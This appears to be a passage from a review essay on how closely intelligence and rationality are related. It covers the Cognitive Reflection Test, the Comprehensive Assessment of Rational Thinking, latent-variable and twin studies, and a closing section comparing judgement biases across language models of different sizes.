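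Two of the outcomes, preferences and beliefs, gave the CRT an advantage over the mathematics test. Meyer and colleagues scored preferences by counting how often people chose the options that high CRT scorers had chosen in earlier research, and many of the beliefs were ones the CRT had already been found to predict. The result for reflection without mathematics is more convincing, because those questions have correct answers and were chosen for having lures.

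Meyer and colleagues also told participants which questions they had got wrong, showed them their answers and let them try again. On the second try, participants no longer had to notice their mistakes but still had to do the same mathematics, so the CRT should work more like an ordinary mathematics test, and it did. When the researchers used the first and second scores together, only the second strongly predicted numeracy (0.55, against 0.11 for the first). The first score was a much better predictor of reflection without mathematics (0.48, against 0.08 for the second).

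This is the best evidence that the test measures whether people notice a mistake without help. But the same procedure shows that much of the failure has another cause. After learning that their answers were wrong, people corrected only 1.2 of their 5.3 errors on average, or 23 per cent, which raised the average score from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8. Some may not have tried hard at the end of a long survey, but many probably didn't know how to solve the problems.

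Even the part of cognitive reflection that depends on noticing an error isn't clearly a disposition. Meyer and colleagues sometimes refer to people's "reflective tendencies" and sometimes to their ability to suppress a wrong intuition. Their experiment separates noticing the error from doing the mathematics, but it can't show whether people who miss the error are careless or less able to detect it.

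### Separating tempting errors from other errors

The usual score counts only correct answers, so it treats a person who says 10 cents the same as one who says 7. Some researchers have tried to isolate the disposition by scoring the two errors differently. Böckenholt; Campitelli and Gerrans; and Sinayev and Peters each assumed that people first resist the lure or give in to it, and that only those who resist then calculate an answer.

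As a simplified example of this scoring, suppose that Carla and Dev each answer eight questions and get four right. Carla gives the tempting answer to the other four, while Dev gives different wrong answers.

| | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 4 |
| Tempting errors | 4 | 0 |
| Other errors | 0 | 4 |
| Resisted the lure | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Correct after resisting | 4 of 4 | 4 of 8 |

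Carla seems able to do the mathematics but often accepts her first answer, while Dev never falls for the tempting answer but often miscalculates. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* uses a simpler version of the same idea by counting the tempting answers people give and treating a low count as a sign of a reflective disposition.

In their review of these studies, Attali and Bar-Hillel report that separating the two steps generally described people's answers better than a single score did. However, Sinayev and Peters found that resisting the lure didn't help predict performance on decision tasks once they accounted for calculation and numeracy. If resistance to lures were the reason the CRT predicts rational thinking, it should have been the more useful of the two scores.

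The scoring also assumes that giving the tempting answer shows carelessness. Someone who doesn't know how to set up the equation may suspect that 10 cents is wrong, find nothing better and write it anyway. They would get the same low score for resistance as someone who never doubted the answer. Tempting errors are also much more common on some questions than on others. In the 2024 study, about 91 per cent of the wrong answers to the drill-and-hammer question were the tempting one. Another question asked how long Jack and Jill would take to finish a bottle of cider together if he drinks one in 6 days and she drinks one in 12. The right answer is 4 days. The most common wrong answer, 9, made up only about 28 per cent of the errors, so most people who failed that question did something other than accept an obvious lure.

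### Questions without numbers

Verbal versions of the test keep the tempting wrong answer but remove the arithmetic. For example, if you are running a race and pass the person in second place, what place are you in? Many people say first, but the answer is second. *Tell Us What You Really Think*, a study of the verbal test, notes that researchers usually treat the tempting answer as unreflective and the correct one as reflective. But a keen runner might give the correct answer at once, without reflecting. Thompson and colleagues found that able people's first intuitions on simple reasoning problems are often correct.

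New questions also help because the original test is so widely used that many participants already know its questions, as Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016) point out in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*. Someone who remembers that the ball costs 5 cents doesn't have to resist the intuitive answer. But prior exposure may matter less than it seems, since Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2023), in *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, found that repetition had little effect on the scores of 14,053 online workers who took the test up to 25 times.

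If lures are what matter, verbal questions with lures should predict bias in a way that ordinary ability tests don't. Erceg, Galić and Ružojčić (2020) tested this in *A reflection on cognitive reflection* with 506 students in Zagreb. The students took a 10-question CRT and solved four belief-bias problems much like the argument about roses and water. They also took a short numeracy test without lures, which included questions about how often a five-sided die would land on an odd number.

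The belief-bias problems involve no arithmetic, yet much of their correlation with other measures disappeared when Erceg and colleagues controlled for numeracy. They concluded that lures do not explain why these tasks predict other outcomes. This goes against the dispositional reading, although the belief-bias measure is noisy because it has only four logic problems.

Meyer and colleagues found more support for it with their eight non-mathematical questions. Scores on these questions and the mathematics test together fully accounted for what the CRT predicted. Only the non-mathematical questions significantly predicted beliefs and preferences, and only the mathematics test predicted numeracy. However, Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis relied heavily on correcting for measurement error. Answering a verbal question also takes intelligence, because people have to understand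 the exact wording and keep the situation in mind, and intelligence tests measure both skills. So even if the CRT measures more than mathematical ability, it may not measure a disposition, and the 2024 study didn't include a test of general intelligence.

### Comparing the test with intelligence

Otero, Salgado and Moscoso (2022) made that comparison in *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities* by combining earlier studies. For each ability, they had 3 to 44 samples, totaling 624 to 20,307 people. Cognitive reflection correlated substantially with every ability they examined, including verbal ability, mechanical-spatial ability and working memory.

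Otero and colleagues found that general intelligence and numerical ability together accounted for 69 per cent of the variance in cognitive reflection. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.83, almost the same as the correlation between SAT scores and g. They also looked for a separate reflection factor, something that different reflection questions share with one another but not with ability tests, and found no evidence of one. The results were similar for the numerical and verbal versions of the test, which is the main difficulty for anyone who hopes that verbal questions will isolate the disposition.

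The other 31 per cent of the variance is harder to interpret. It may not all be noise, because meta-analyses of this type usually correct for measurement error. It could include knowledge that helps with particular questions, or carefulness on some questions but not others. But cognitive reflection seems to add little to intelligence tests' predictions. In *Cognitive reflection and general mental ability as predictors of job performance*, Salgado, Otero and Moscoso (2019) found in four samples that cognitive reflection predicted grades and ratings of job performance about as well as general ability did, but that adding it to general ability improved the predictions only slightly.

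Timothy Bates took a different approach in 2025. Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, reports that Bates analysed data on 1,570 people from a study of twins in Brisbane. The participants had taken the CRT and tests of vocabulary, numerical reasoning and patterns in sequences of letters and numbers.

*Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*, a summary by the intelligence-testing company RiotIQ, describes three models that Bates compared. In the first, what the CRT measures is completely separate from intelligence. In the second, the two overlap, but the CRT also measures something of its own. In the third, intelligence covers everything systematic that the CRT measures. The third model fitted best, and Bates told Dolan that the CRT is "a great little IQ test". A single factor accounted for both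 kinds of score, and adding a separate one for rational thinking didn't explain the scores any better.

Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so Bates could also estimate how much of the overlap between intelligence and CRT scores is genetic. If one twin's intelligence score predicts the other twin's CRT score better in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs, genes probably affect both scores. Bates found that both scores were strongly heritable and that much of the overlap was genetic.

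His test of reflection had only a few questions, which makes its scores noisy. Noise tends to weaken correlations, so it can't explain why the CRT was so closely related to the intelligence tests. But it could hide a separate disposition, because researchers can detect one only from what the reflection questions have in common beyond intelligence, and that is hard to measure with a few questions. The original three questions, for example, allow only four possible scores, and more than half of Toplak's students scored zero. The separate factor didn't improve the model, but this is therefore weak evidence that no such disposition exists.

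Twin data help with part of this problem, because random test errors don't run in families. If people inherited a tendency to check their answers that was unrelated to intelligence, it should make twins' CRT scores more alike than their intelligence alone would. But a habit that only one twin learned, perhaps from a demanding teacher, would make their scores less alike, and the twin method can't distinguish this from random error. Bates's results therefore count more against a large inherited disposition than against a learned one.

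The study also does not establish Bates's claim that irrationality in general is just low intelligence. The CRT is only one kind of task, and none of its questions involves strong opinions or judgements of oneself. Burgoyne et al. used a wider range of rationality tests and found a correlation of 0.54 with general intelligence after correcting for measurement error, which is far from a perfect overlap.

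### How much of a dissociation is left

Cognitive reflection is clearly related to intelligence even before any correction for noise. Toplak and her colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between the CRT and their broader measure of ability, and they cite earlier results of 0.43 to 0.45. At these correlations, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people will also score higher on the CRT about 63 to 65 per cent of the time. Stanovich and West report weaker links with intelligence for most reasoning tasks. By contrast, myside bias has almost no correlation with intelligence, and the bias blind spot is sometimes slightly larger in more able people.

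Cognitive reflection is therefore the weakest of the three cases for a dissociation, and it offers hardly any support for one if the results of Otero and colleagues and of Bates hold up.

The best reason for doubt is the 2024 collaboration, which found that people differ in whether they notice a mistake without help, and that mathematical skill doesn't fully explain the difference. General intelligence might. Researchers could test this by repeating the second-chance experiment with a longer test and a full set of intelligence tests. If first-attempt scores still predicted reflection on other questions among people of equal intelligence and mathematical skill, the case for cognitive reflection as a disposition would be much stronger.

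Even if intelligence explained all the differences between people, people would still do less unprompted than they are capable of. Participants in the 2024 study solved nearly 50% more questions once they knew which answers were wrong, although their intelligence had not changed.

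## How separate intelligence and rationality are when measured together

Most of the correlations so far come from studies of a single bias or one short test. Some researchers have given the same people many reasoning problems and several ability tests. In these studies, intelligence and rationality correlate at about 0.5 to 0.7, well above the 0.20 to 0.35 that Stanovich and West report for most single tasks. Much of the gap is statistical, because the usual ways of studying one bias understate its correlation with intelligence.

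### Why an observed correlation can be too low

The most common reason is noise. A test score depends partly on what the test measures and partly on luck, such as a good guess or a lapse of concentration. A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that doesn't come from luck. Luck widens the spread of scores without strengthening the link between two tests, so the correlation shrinks:

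observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose that rationality and intelligence truly correlate at 0.54, and that the rationality test has a reliability of 0.5 and the intelligence test 0.9. Measurement error multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, here 0.67, so the observed correlation will be about 0.36. The apparent shared variance falls from 29 to 13 per cent. These reliabilities are realistic, since in the study by Burgoyne et al. the rationality tests had reliabilities of 0.44 to 0.69 and the fluid intelligence tests 0.81 to 0.88.

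Testing people of similar ability also lowers the correlation. If the true correlation is again 0.54 and there is no noise, someone 15 IQ points above average, which is one standard deviation in the general population, will on average be 0.54 standard deviations above the mean in rationality. If only students are tested, and their IQs have a standard deviation of 9, a student one standard deviation above the student average is only 9 points ahead. Her expected advantage in rationality is then 0.54 × 9/15, or 0.324 population standard deviations. Other factors still contribute a variance of 1 − 0.54², or 0.708, so the variance in rationality among the students is 0.324² + 0.708 = 0.813, and the standard deviation is 0.902. The correlation among the students is therefore 0.324/0.902, or 0.36.

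In general, if u is the spread of ability in the sample divided by the spread in the population, and r is the correlation in the population:

correlation in the sample = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

If noise has already reduced the correlation to 0.36, testing only these students will reduce it further, to 0.23. The spread in this example is 60 per cent of the national spread, about the same as among Stanovich and West's students. A correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 in such a sample is therefore compatible with a correlation above 0.5 between the underlying traits in the general population.

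But neither effect can turn a positive correlation into zero. With the same noise and the same students, an observed correlation of 0.05 would correspond to a true correlation of only about 0.12. The near-zero results for myside bias therefore need another explanation.

The third problem is that a study has no bias score for each person when participants see only one version of a framing problem. Each person's single rating depends on their opinion of the operation as well as on the wording. Suppose the standard deviation is 1.2 points for opinions and 0.4 for susceptibility to the wording. The variances are then 1.44 and 0.16, so susceptibility accounts for only 10 per cent of the variance in the ratings, and the rating has a reliability of 0.1 as a measure of bias. Even if true susceptibility correlated with intelligence at 0.54, the formula would give an observed correlation of only 0.16,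 and a study would need several hundred people to detect that dependably.

Showing everyone both versions avoids this but gives them a hint, and some such hints are usually unavoidable when a study measures many biases in the same people.

### The Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking

In 2016 Stanovich, West and Toplak published a test of this kind, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), in their book *The Rationality Quotient*. Asked about its purpose in *Interview with Keith Stanovich (2016)* (Visser, 2016), Stanovich said that "what gets measured gets valued". He wanted to show that psychologists could measure rational thinking as systematically as they measure intelligence.

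The full test takes up to three hours and has 20 subtests. Sixteen pose problems or test knowledge in areas such as probabilistic reasoning, scientific reasoning, framing, overconfidence and financial literacy. The other four are questionnaires about beliefs that Stanovich thinks hinder good reasoning, such as superstitions and conspiracy theories. Four further questionnaires measure thinking dispositions, including actively open-minded thinking (AOT), but don't count towards the total score.

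According to the Scattered Thoughts blog's detailed notes on the book, 350 paid volunteers took the full CART in a laboratory and 397 people took it online. The total score correlated at 0.695 with a composite of three short verbal tests (antonyms, analogies and a word checklist), so the two measures share 48 per cent of their variance. If both scores follow a bell curve, whoever has the higher verbal score in a randomly chosen pair will also have the higher CART score about 74 per cent of the time. A shorter form, which 372 students took, correlated with ability at 0.50.

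A test made largely of familiar bias tasks can correlate with ability at almost 0.7, though the tasks themselves rarely exceed 0.35, because adding up many scores cancels out much of what is peculiar to each. Stanovich gives the total score a reliability of 0.86, which implies that the subtests correlate with each other at only about 0.23 on average. If all 20 counted equally, they would need an average correlation with ability of only 0.36 for the total to reach 0.695. Intelligence is therefore a fairly good guide to how someone will do over the whole three-hour test, even though it is a poor guide to whether they will get one particular problem right.

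### Ritchie's objection

Ritchie (2017), in *Review of: The Rationality Quotient*, argued that this correlation undermines the book. The book presents rationality as something that IQ tests "ignore", yet three short verbal tests predict nearly half of the variance in its own measure of rationality. Ritchie mistakenly puts the shared variance at "over two thirds". He expected the overlap to grow with a fuller IQ test and a correction for noise, and he is probably right. If the verbal composite had a reliability of 0.9, correcting for noise would raise the correlation to about 0.79. However, this correction treats everything the CART subtests don't share as noise, and some of it is surely real skill at particular kinds of problem.

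Ritchie's other complaint is the lack of any attempt to show incremental validity, meaning that the CART predicts important outcomes better than an IQ test does alone. Without such evidence, he warns, psychologists may commit the "jangle" fallacy of assuming that two tests measure different things because they have different names.

Stanovich had told Visser the year before that incremental validity wasn't a goal. He compares rational thinking to driving skill. If braking, cornering and knowing the road rules all help prevent accidents, they are all part of good driving, however closely they correlate. Likewise, avoiding base-rate neglect is part of rational thinking whether or not an IQ test predicts it.

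According to Scattered Thoughts, the book says its authors would still be pleased if the CART turned out to measure only intelligence, because it would do so with problems of more obvious practical use than obscure vocabulary. Scattered Thoughts also reports the book's point that a strong correlation leaves room for exceptions. For example, reading comprehension correlates with IQ at 0.6 to 0.7, yet dyslexia is still a useful concept.

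The point about exceptions is correct, since at a correlation of 0.695 about a quarter of people with above-average ability will have below-average CART scores. Ritchie agrees that there is "still room for smart people to do stupid things". But this is a much weaker claim than saying that intelligence tests leave rationality out. A psychologist who wants to use the three-hour CART also needs to know whether those exceptions matter outside the test.

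Research with an older test, the Decision-Making Competence inventory, suggests that rationality scores predict how people's decisions turn out beyond what intelligence predicts. Burgoyne et al. cite a 2007 study by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues in which scores on the inventory correlated at 0.61 with Raven's matrices, a test of fluid intelligence. People with low scores reported more bad outcomes from their decisions, even after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence. This is the kind of evidence Ritchie asked for, and the CART covers most of the same skills. The evidence isn't conclusive, because controlling for a noisy measure of intelligence doesn't remove all of intelligence's effect.

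Although noise and narrow samples make the link between intelligence and rationality look too weak, obvious questions can inflate it, so 0.695 may be too high as an estimate of how far intelligence protects people in daily life. The CART is supposed to measure what people typically do, but Scattered Thoughts objects that anyone with relevant training can see what most of the questions are testing. If a question obviously calls for Bayes' rule, people don't have to notice for themselves that the rule applies, which is the step Stanovich expects ability to help with least. The blog also reports that the test's authors expect correlations with ability to rise if researchers show each person both versions of a problem.

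### A latent correlation of 0.54

Burgoyne et al. removed the noise statistically instead of making the test longer. They estimated latent variables, which represent what several tests have in common. The random error in one test is unrelated to the random error in another, so in theory the latent variables exclude it.

Their 331 participants were aged 18 to 35 and came from the Georgia Institute of Technology and the surrounding city of Atlanta. About half had never been to college, so the range of ability was much wider than in a student sample. Over three sessions of two hours, they took ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality:

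- The selection task, with 10 problems like the one with cards showing A, K, 4 and 7.
- The conjunction fallacy, with seven problems. The best known describes a woman called Linda who sounds like a feminist activist, and many people think it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller.
- Stereotype base-rate neglect, in which the description of a person conflicts with the make-up of the group he or she comes from.
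- Diagnostic base-rate neglect, with problems like the virus test.

Surprisingly, people who did better on every other kind of test gave answers further from the correct one on the diagnostic problems. In the skin-cancer problem, for example, the correct answer is 67 per cent. Someone who ignores the base rate and says 99.5 per cent is 32.5 points out, while someone who guesses 50 per cent is only 17 points out. Scoring answers by their distance from the correct one may partly explain the pattern, though other scoring methods gave a similar result. Burgoyne et al. suspect that the wording confused people, since some problems left out the rate of false positives. They dropped this test, so their estimate of rationality depends on the other three.

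The latent variables for rationality and general intelligence correlated at 0.54, so they share 29 per cent of their variance. A model that treated them as a single variable fitted the data much worse. This is strong evidence that these rationality tests are not just noisy intelligence tests.

However, the rationality variable is narrower than its name suggests. It accounts for 74 per cent of the variance in the conjunction problems and 33 per cent in the stereotype problems, but only 11 per cent in the selection task. The selection task had a reliability of 0.66, so more than half of the variance in its scores reflects consistent differences between people that the rationality variable does not account for. Most participants also got nearly every selection problem wrong, averaging 0.74 out of 10, and this clustering of scores near zero lowers the task's correlations with the other measures.

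The stereotype problems have a different weakness, because their supposedly correct answers are debatable. In one, Kurt works long hours on Wall Street and wears Armani suits, but he comes from a group where farmhouse dwellers outnumber condo dwellers by about 332 to 1. If a man like Kurt is 300 times more likely to be found among condo dwellers than among farmhouse dwellers, the odds that he lives in a condo are almost even. Burgoyne et al. accept that reasonable people could disagree about these problems. Some of the variance that intelligence doesn't explain may therefore come from differences in judgement about where Wall Street bankers live.

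### The part played by attention control

Burgoyne et al. were especially interested in attention control, the ability to keep one's thoughts and actions on a goal when an automatic response gets in the way. In one of their tests, an asterisk flashes on one side of the screen and a letter appears for a tenth of a second on the other. People can identify the letter only if they resist looking at the flash. Resisting the flash is similar to holding back a tempting answer, but it involves no reasoning or arithmetic.

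Rationality correlated with attention control at 0.49, with working memory at 0.44 and with fluid intelligence at 0.56. Once the researchers accounted for attention control, rationality's link with working memory fell to 0.10 and was no longer significant, while its link with fluid intelligence fell to 0.32. People with a large working memory therefore seem to reason better mainly because they control their attention well. Fluid intelligence also seems to help in other ways, perhaps by helping people think of alternative answers.

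This fits Stanovich's model, in which ability helps people sustain an override. But attention control is hard to separate from fluid intelligence in these data. The two initially correlated at 0.93, which was not significantly different from 1. Burgoyne et al. then removed the attention test most closely related to fluid intelligence, and the correlation fell to about 0.84. Their conclusion about what attention control does on its own depends on removing that test.

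The study also can't show what makes up the other 71 per cent of the variance in rationality. Burgoyne et al. suggest thinking dispositions and learned rules of probability, but measured neither. They cite an earlier result by West and colleagues in which a composite measure of dispositions explained only 3 per cent of the variance in rationality beyond SAT scores.

### Do bias tasks share a common factor?

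A correlation between intelligence and rationality is easiest to interpret if rationality is one trait, but the evidence that it is one is mixed. In the CART, the strongest component explains 30.7 per cent of the variance in the 20 subtests. General intelligence explains about 40 per cent of the variance in a varied set of mental tests, so the CART subtests are less strongly correlated with each other, but they clearly share some variance.

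Much of what the three rationality tests share could be intelligence, so Burgoyne et al. fitted a model with a general factor behind all of the tests and an extra factor behind the rationality tests. They found evidence for the extra factor, and each rationality test was more closely related to it than to the general factor. However, the two tests most closely related to the extra factor both use descriptions of people that can lead participants to violate the laws of probability. Someone who has learned to distrust such descriptions would do well on both tests without being more rational in general. Burgoyne et al. acknowledge that the similar format may have strengthened the factor.

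Other studies give reasons to doubt that there is a single rationality factor. Several teams that looked for one found multiple factors. Jackson and colleagues found that ability and two measures of confidence fully explained the correlations among their reasoning tests, which would leave no common rationality factor.

Stanovich sees no reason why all the parts of rational thinking should rise and fall together. Teaching someone about base rates, for example, shouldn't make them more patient with money. This position is sensible, but it means that no single number can express how closely intelligence and rationality are related, because the result depends on which biases a researcher includes.

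### Which biases the tests include

| Bias or task | CART | Burgoyne et al. |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate neglect | Yes | Yes |
| Conjunction fallacy | Yes | Yes |
| Selection task | Yes | Yes |
| Framing and anchoring | Yes | No |
| Belief bias | Yes | No |
| Cognitive reflection | Yes | No |
| Overconfidence | Yes | No |
| Myside bias | Yes | No |
| Bias blind spot | No | No |

The correlation of 0.54 therefore gives no information about myside bias, for which Stanovich et al. report very little relation to intelligence. The CART does include myside bias, but only as one of 20 subtests. In the simplified calculation above, replacing one of the 20 with a subtest unrelated to ability would lower the total score's correlation with ability only from 0.695 to about 0.66. So the whole test can correlate highly with ability even if one subtest does not correlate with it at all.

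The myside subtest's influence may be even smaller, because the subtests don't count equally. Scattered Thoughts reports that a short test of only probabilistic, statistical and scientific reasoning correlated at 0.88 with the full CART. The blog also describes the myside subtest as weak, because it compares people's opinions with their ratings of arguments, and those opinions may already rest on the same arguments.

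Ritchie's criticism is therefore fair for reasoning about probability and evidence, which makes up most of what these tests measure. It doesn't apply to myside bias or the bias blind spot, the two cases where intelligence seems to help least.

### Dispositions that go with intelligence

Thinking dispositions are the obvious candidate to explain much of the rationality that ability doesn't, though they are themselves related to ability. *Is IQ related to actively open-minded thinking?* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) found a correlation of 0.43 between IQ and actively open-minded thinking (AOT) in a sample of 670 people. It notes that other studies also report positive correlations, from small to medium. Intelligent people may be more open-minded, but because AOT is measured by questionnaire, they may just be better at recognising which answers sound open-minded.

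The correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and open-mindedness makes it harder to tell what a correlation between intelligence and rationality means. Suppose that only open-mindedness made people rational, and that the two correlated at 0.5. Intelligence would still correlate with rationality at 0.43 × 0.5, or about 0.22, because intelligent people tend to be more open-minded. That is within the range Stanovich and West report for single tasks. Open-mindedness could likewise predict rationality partly because open-minded people tend to be more intelligent.

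In the CART data, AOT predicted the total score better than SAT scores did when both were used together. But the comparison was uneven, because the SAT scores were self-reported and about half of the online participants had no SAT score.

### Forecasts and cooperation

Two recent studies looked at behaviour instead of scores on bias tests. In one, *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations*, Dawson (2025) compared 3,946 English people's estimates of their chances of living to certain ages with official life tables. All of them were over 50. People with higher IQs made substantially smaller errors, and their estimates were less noisy.

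According to the University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions*, people in the lowest 2.5 per cent for IQ made errors more than twice as large as those of people in the top 2.5 per cent. These groups are far apart, with average IQs of about 65 and 135 on a bell curve, so the difference between two people of more ordinary ability would be much smaller.

Dawson also tested whether intelligence causes the better forecasts. Parents pass genetic variants to their children more or less at random, so variants linked to higher IQ can stand in for randomly assigning intelligence, which no one could do. People with more of these variants also made better forecasts. This makes it less likely that something else, such as poor health in old age, both lowered people's test scores and made their forecasts worse. The method assumes that the variants affect forecasts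 only through intelligence, but they may also affect people's health or how long they stay in education.

The forecasts test epistemic rationality, but they have no tempting wrong answer like the 10-cent one. They mainly require people to know roughly how long others live and to express this as a probability. PsyPost's *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan* lists number puzzles and memory tasks among the IQ tests, so some of the overlap may be skill with numbers. A life table also doesn't account for an individual's health, so a seriously ill person who correctly expects to die young would count as making a large error.

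In *Rationality and Cooperation*, Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026) measured instrumental rationality by the consistency of people's choices. In each of 25 rounds, 256 participants divided points between two accounts, knowing that a computer would pay out one account at random. The price of a point in each account changed from round to round. People got high scores if their choices never contradicted one another and if they didn't put more points into the account where points cost more.

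Participants then played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against others with similar scores. Each player earned 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. After every round, the same pair had a 75 per cent chance of playing again, so cooperating could earn more in the long run. The most consistent quarter of participants were no more cooperative than the rest in the first round, but by the last games they cooperated almost 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for everyone else.

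The researchers then estimated which strategy each person was following and distinguished two kinds of mistake. A player whose strategy is to cooperate at first and then copy her partner's last move makes an action error if she means to cooperate but defects, and a transition error if she fails to register that her partner has defected. In the second half of the session, the most consistent players made action errors 2.4 per cent of the time, compared with 8.5 per cent for the others. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues conclude that rationality helps people carry out a strategy, while intelligence helps them keep track of where they are in it.

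The division is less clear than this suggests. The most consistent players also made fewer transition errors in the second half (1.8 against 3.8 per cent, a statistically significant difference). The claim about intelligence comes mainly from an earlier experiment by Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, who grouped people by IQ. Everyone in the new experiment took a short form of Raven's matrices, and the researchers describe the link between these scores and consistency as mild. But their main comparisons of cooperation and errors don't adjust for the scores, so intelligence could account for some of the advantage they attribute to rationality.

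## Judgement biases in more capable language models

People with higher test scores do somewhat better on most bias tasks, but not at avoiding myside bias. Researchers can look for a similar pattern in language models by comparing large, recent models with smaller, older ones. The best-known tempting errors had largely vanished by 2023. But similar errors return when researchers disguise a familiar problem, and a few biases depend little on a model's size.

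### How researchers test a model

Researchers usually put a task written for people into a prompt and score the reply. Replies vary from run to run, so they often ask the same question several times. Unlike a human participant, a model starts each new conversation with no record of the last, so a researcher can give it both versions of a framing problem without the first influencing its answer to the second.

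The first problem is that the classic tasks are in the training data. Many web pages explain the bat-and-ball problem, so a model could answer "5 cents" without working anything out. To detect this, researchers write new items with the same structure. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) includes one in which a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The model has to give the price of the rice cooker. The correct answer is (200 − 40)/2, or $80, and the tempting answer is 200 − 40, or $160. A model that has memorised only "5 cents" will get this wrong, and a reply of $160 shows that it made the intuitive error. A late version of GPT-3, OpenAI's main model before ChatGPT, answered $160.

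Changing the numbers in a problem can show whether a model has memorised the answer, but not whether it has memorised the method. According to *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025), researchers often define memorisation as failing to generalise from familiar problems to systematically modified ones. By that standard, a model that halves the difference on every "costs more than" question has done more than memorise, much like a student who has learned the trick.

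Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, checked for memorised answers by changing names and numbers in three well-known tests. GPT-4o scored 0.882 on both the old and new questions, while DeepSeek-V2.5 went from 0.647 to 0.588. All the scores in this check are multiples of 1/17, so DeepSeek's drop is probably one question. Zhou and colleagues conclude that memorisation didn't affect their results much. But the new questions kept most of the original wording, so a model could still recognise the kind of problem.

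The second mistake is to treat questionnaire answers as behaviour. Zhou and colleagues also gave models questionnaires about their own thinking. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, got the maximum score of 1.00 for preferring rational thinking, ahead of OpenAI's o1 at 0.84. Yet on the abstract selection task, a four-card reasoning problem, Qwen scored 0.33 and o1 scored 1.00. On actively open-minded thinking (AOT), six models scored between 0.71 and 0.79, close to the human average of 0.72, although they differed widely on the reasoning tasks. A model can learn from text which answers sound open-minded without changing how it handles problems.

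### How tempting errors rose and then fell

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) tested 455 people and ten OpenAI models on 150 new cognitive reflection problems. The smallest models mostly gave answers such as "a lot", which were neither right nor tempting. Larger models mostly gave the tempting wrong answer, but the ChatGPT models almost never did.

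| | Correct | Tempting error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

The rise makes some sense, because a model has to understand a question fairly well before it can fall for the trap in it. GPT-3-davinci-003 could also do the arithmetic. It got every bat-and-ball item right when Hagendorff and Fabi removed the phrase "more than", which made the items much simpler.

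Questions with a false assumption gave a similar result. One example was where on their bodies whales have their gills, though whales have none. GPT-3-davinci-003 accepted the assumption in 72 per cent of 50 such questions. Hagendorff and colleagues counted only cases in which it gave the relevant fact when asked directly, so these errors did not come from a lack of knowledge. ChatGPT-4 identified the false assumption 88 per cent of the time.

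Writing out the steps explains part of the improvement. Most ChatGPT replies included some working, known as chain-of-thought reasoning. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra, its tempting but wrong answers fell from 80 to 29 per cent, but its correct answers rose only from 5 to 28 per cent because it often made mistakes in the algebra. ChatGPT-4 got 95 per cent right when it could show its working, and still got 88 per cent right when told to give the shortest possible answer. Most of its advantage therefore remained without written working. Similarly, Thompson and colleagues found that the right answer to a simple problem is often the first one that able people think of.

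Solved examples in the prompt can have much the same effect as a larger model. With 30 of them, GPT-3-davinci-003 went from 0 to 78 per cent correct on the bat-and-ball items. OpenAI didn't disclose how it trained the ChatGPT models, so the study can't separate the effects of size, better training and more exposure to such problems.

### Broader tests in 2025

Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on tasks ranging from logic to economic games. Larger and newer models generally did better. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5, two of the strongest, did poorly on tests of belief bias, the bias blind spot and the illusion of control (the belief that one can influence chance events, for example by choosing one's own lottery ticket).

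Zhou and colleagues then tested newer models on the reasoning tasks, biases and questionnaires, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In the table, 1 is the most rational score.

| | People | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
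| Belief bias | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bias blind spot | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Illusion of control | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of 17 measures | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

GPT-4o did poorly on belief bias, but both newer DeepSeek models had perfect scores. Results on the illusion of control got worse, but every model scored 0, 0.5 or 1 on it, which suggests there were only a couple of questions, so a single different answer could change the result. Reasoning training didn't reliably help, since o1 beat GPT-4o overall but DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly below DeepSeek-V3.

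The blind-spot scores barely differ from the human average, but it isn't clear what they mean. A model might answer the self-rating questions as itself or as the human participant it is imitating. If it answers as itself, it may well be right to rate itself less prone than people to some bias, but the test would still count that rating as a blind spot.

### Forty-five models and eight biases

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, looked more closely at model size. With psychologists, they wrote 220 scenario templates, filled the blanks with different words and numbers, and collected more than 2.8 million replies from 45 models. A model's score is 1 minus the share of its replies that showed the bias. Average scores ranged from 0.427 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, to 0.822 for OpenAI's o4-mini.

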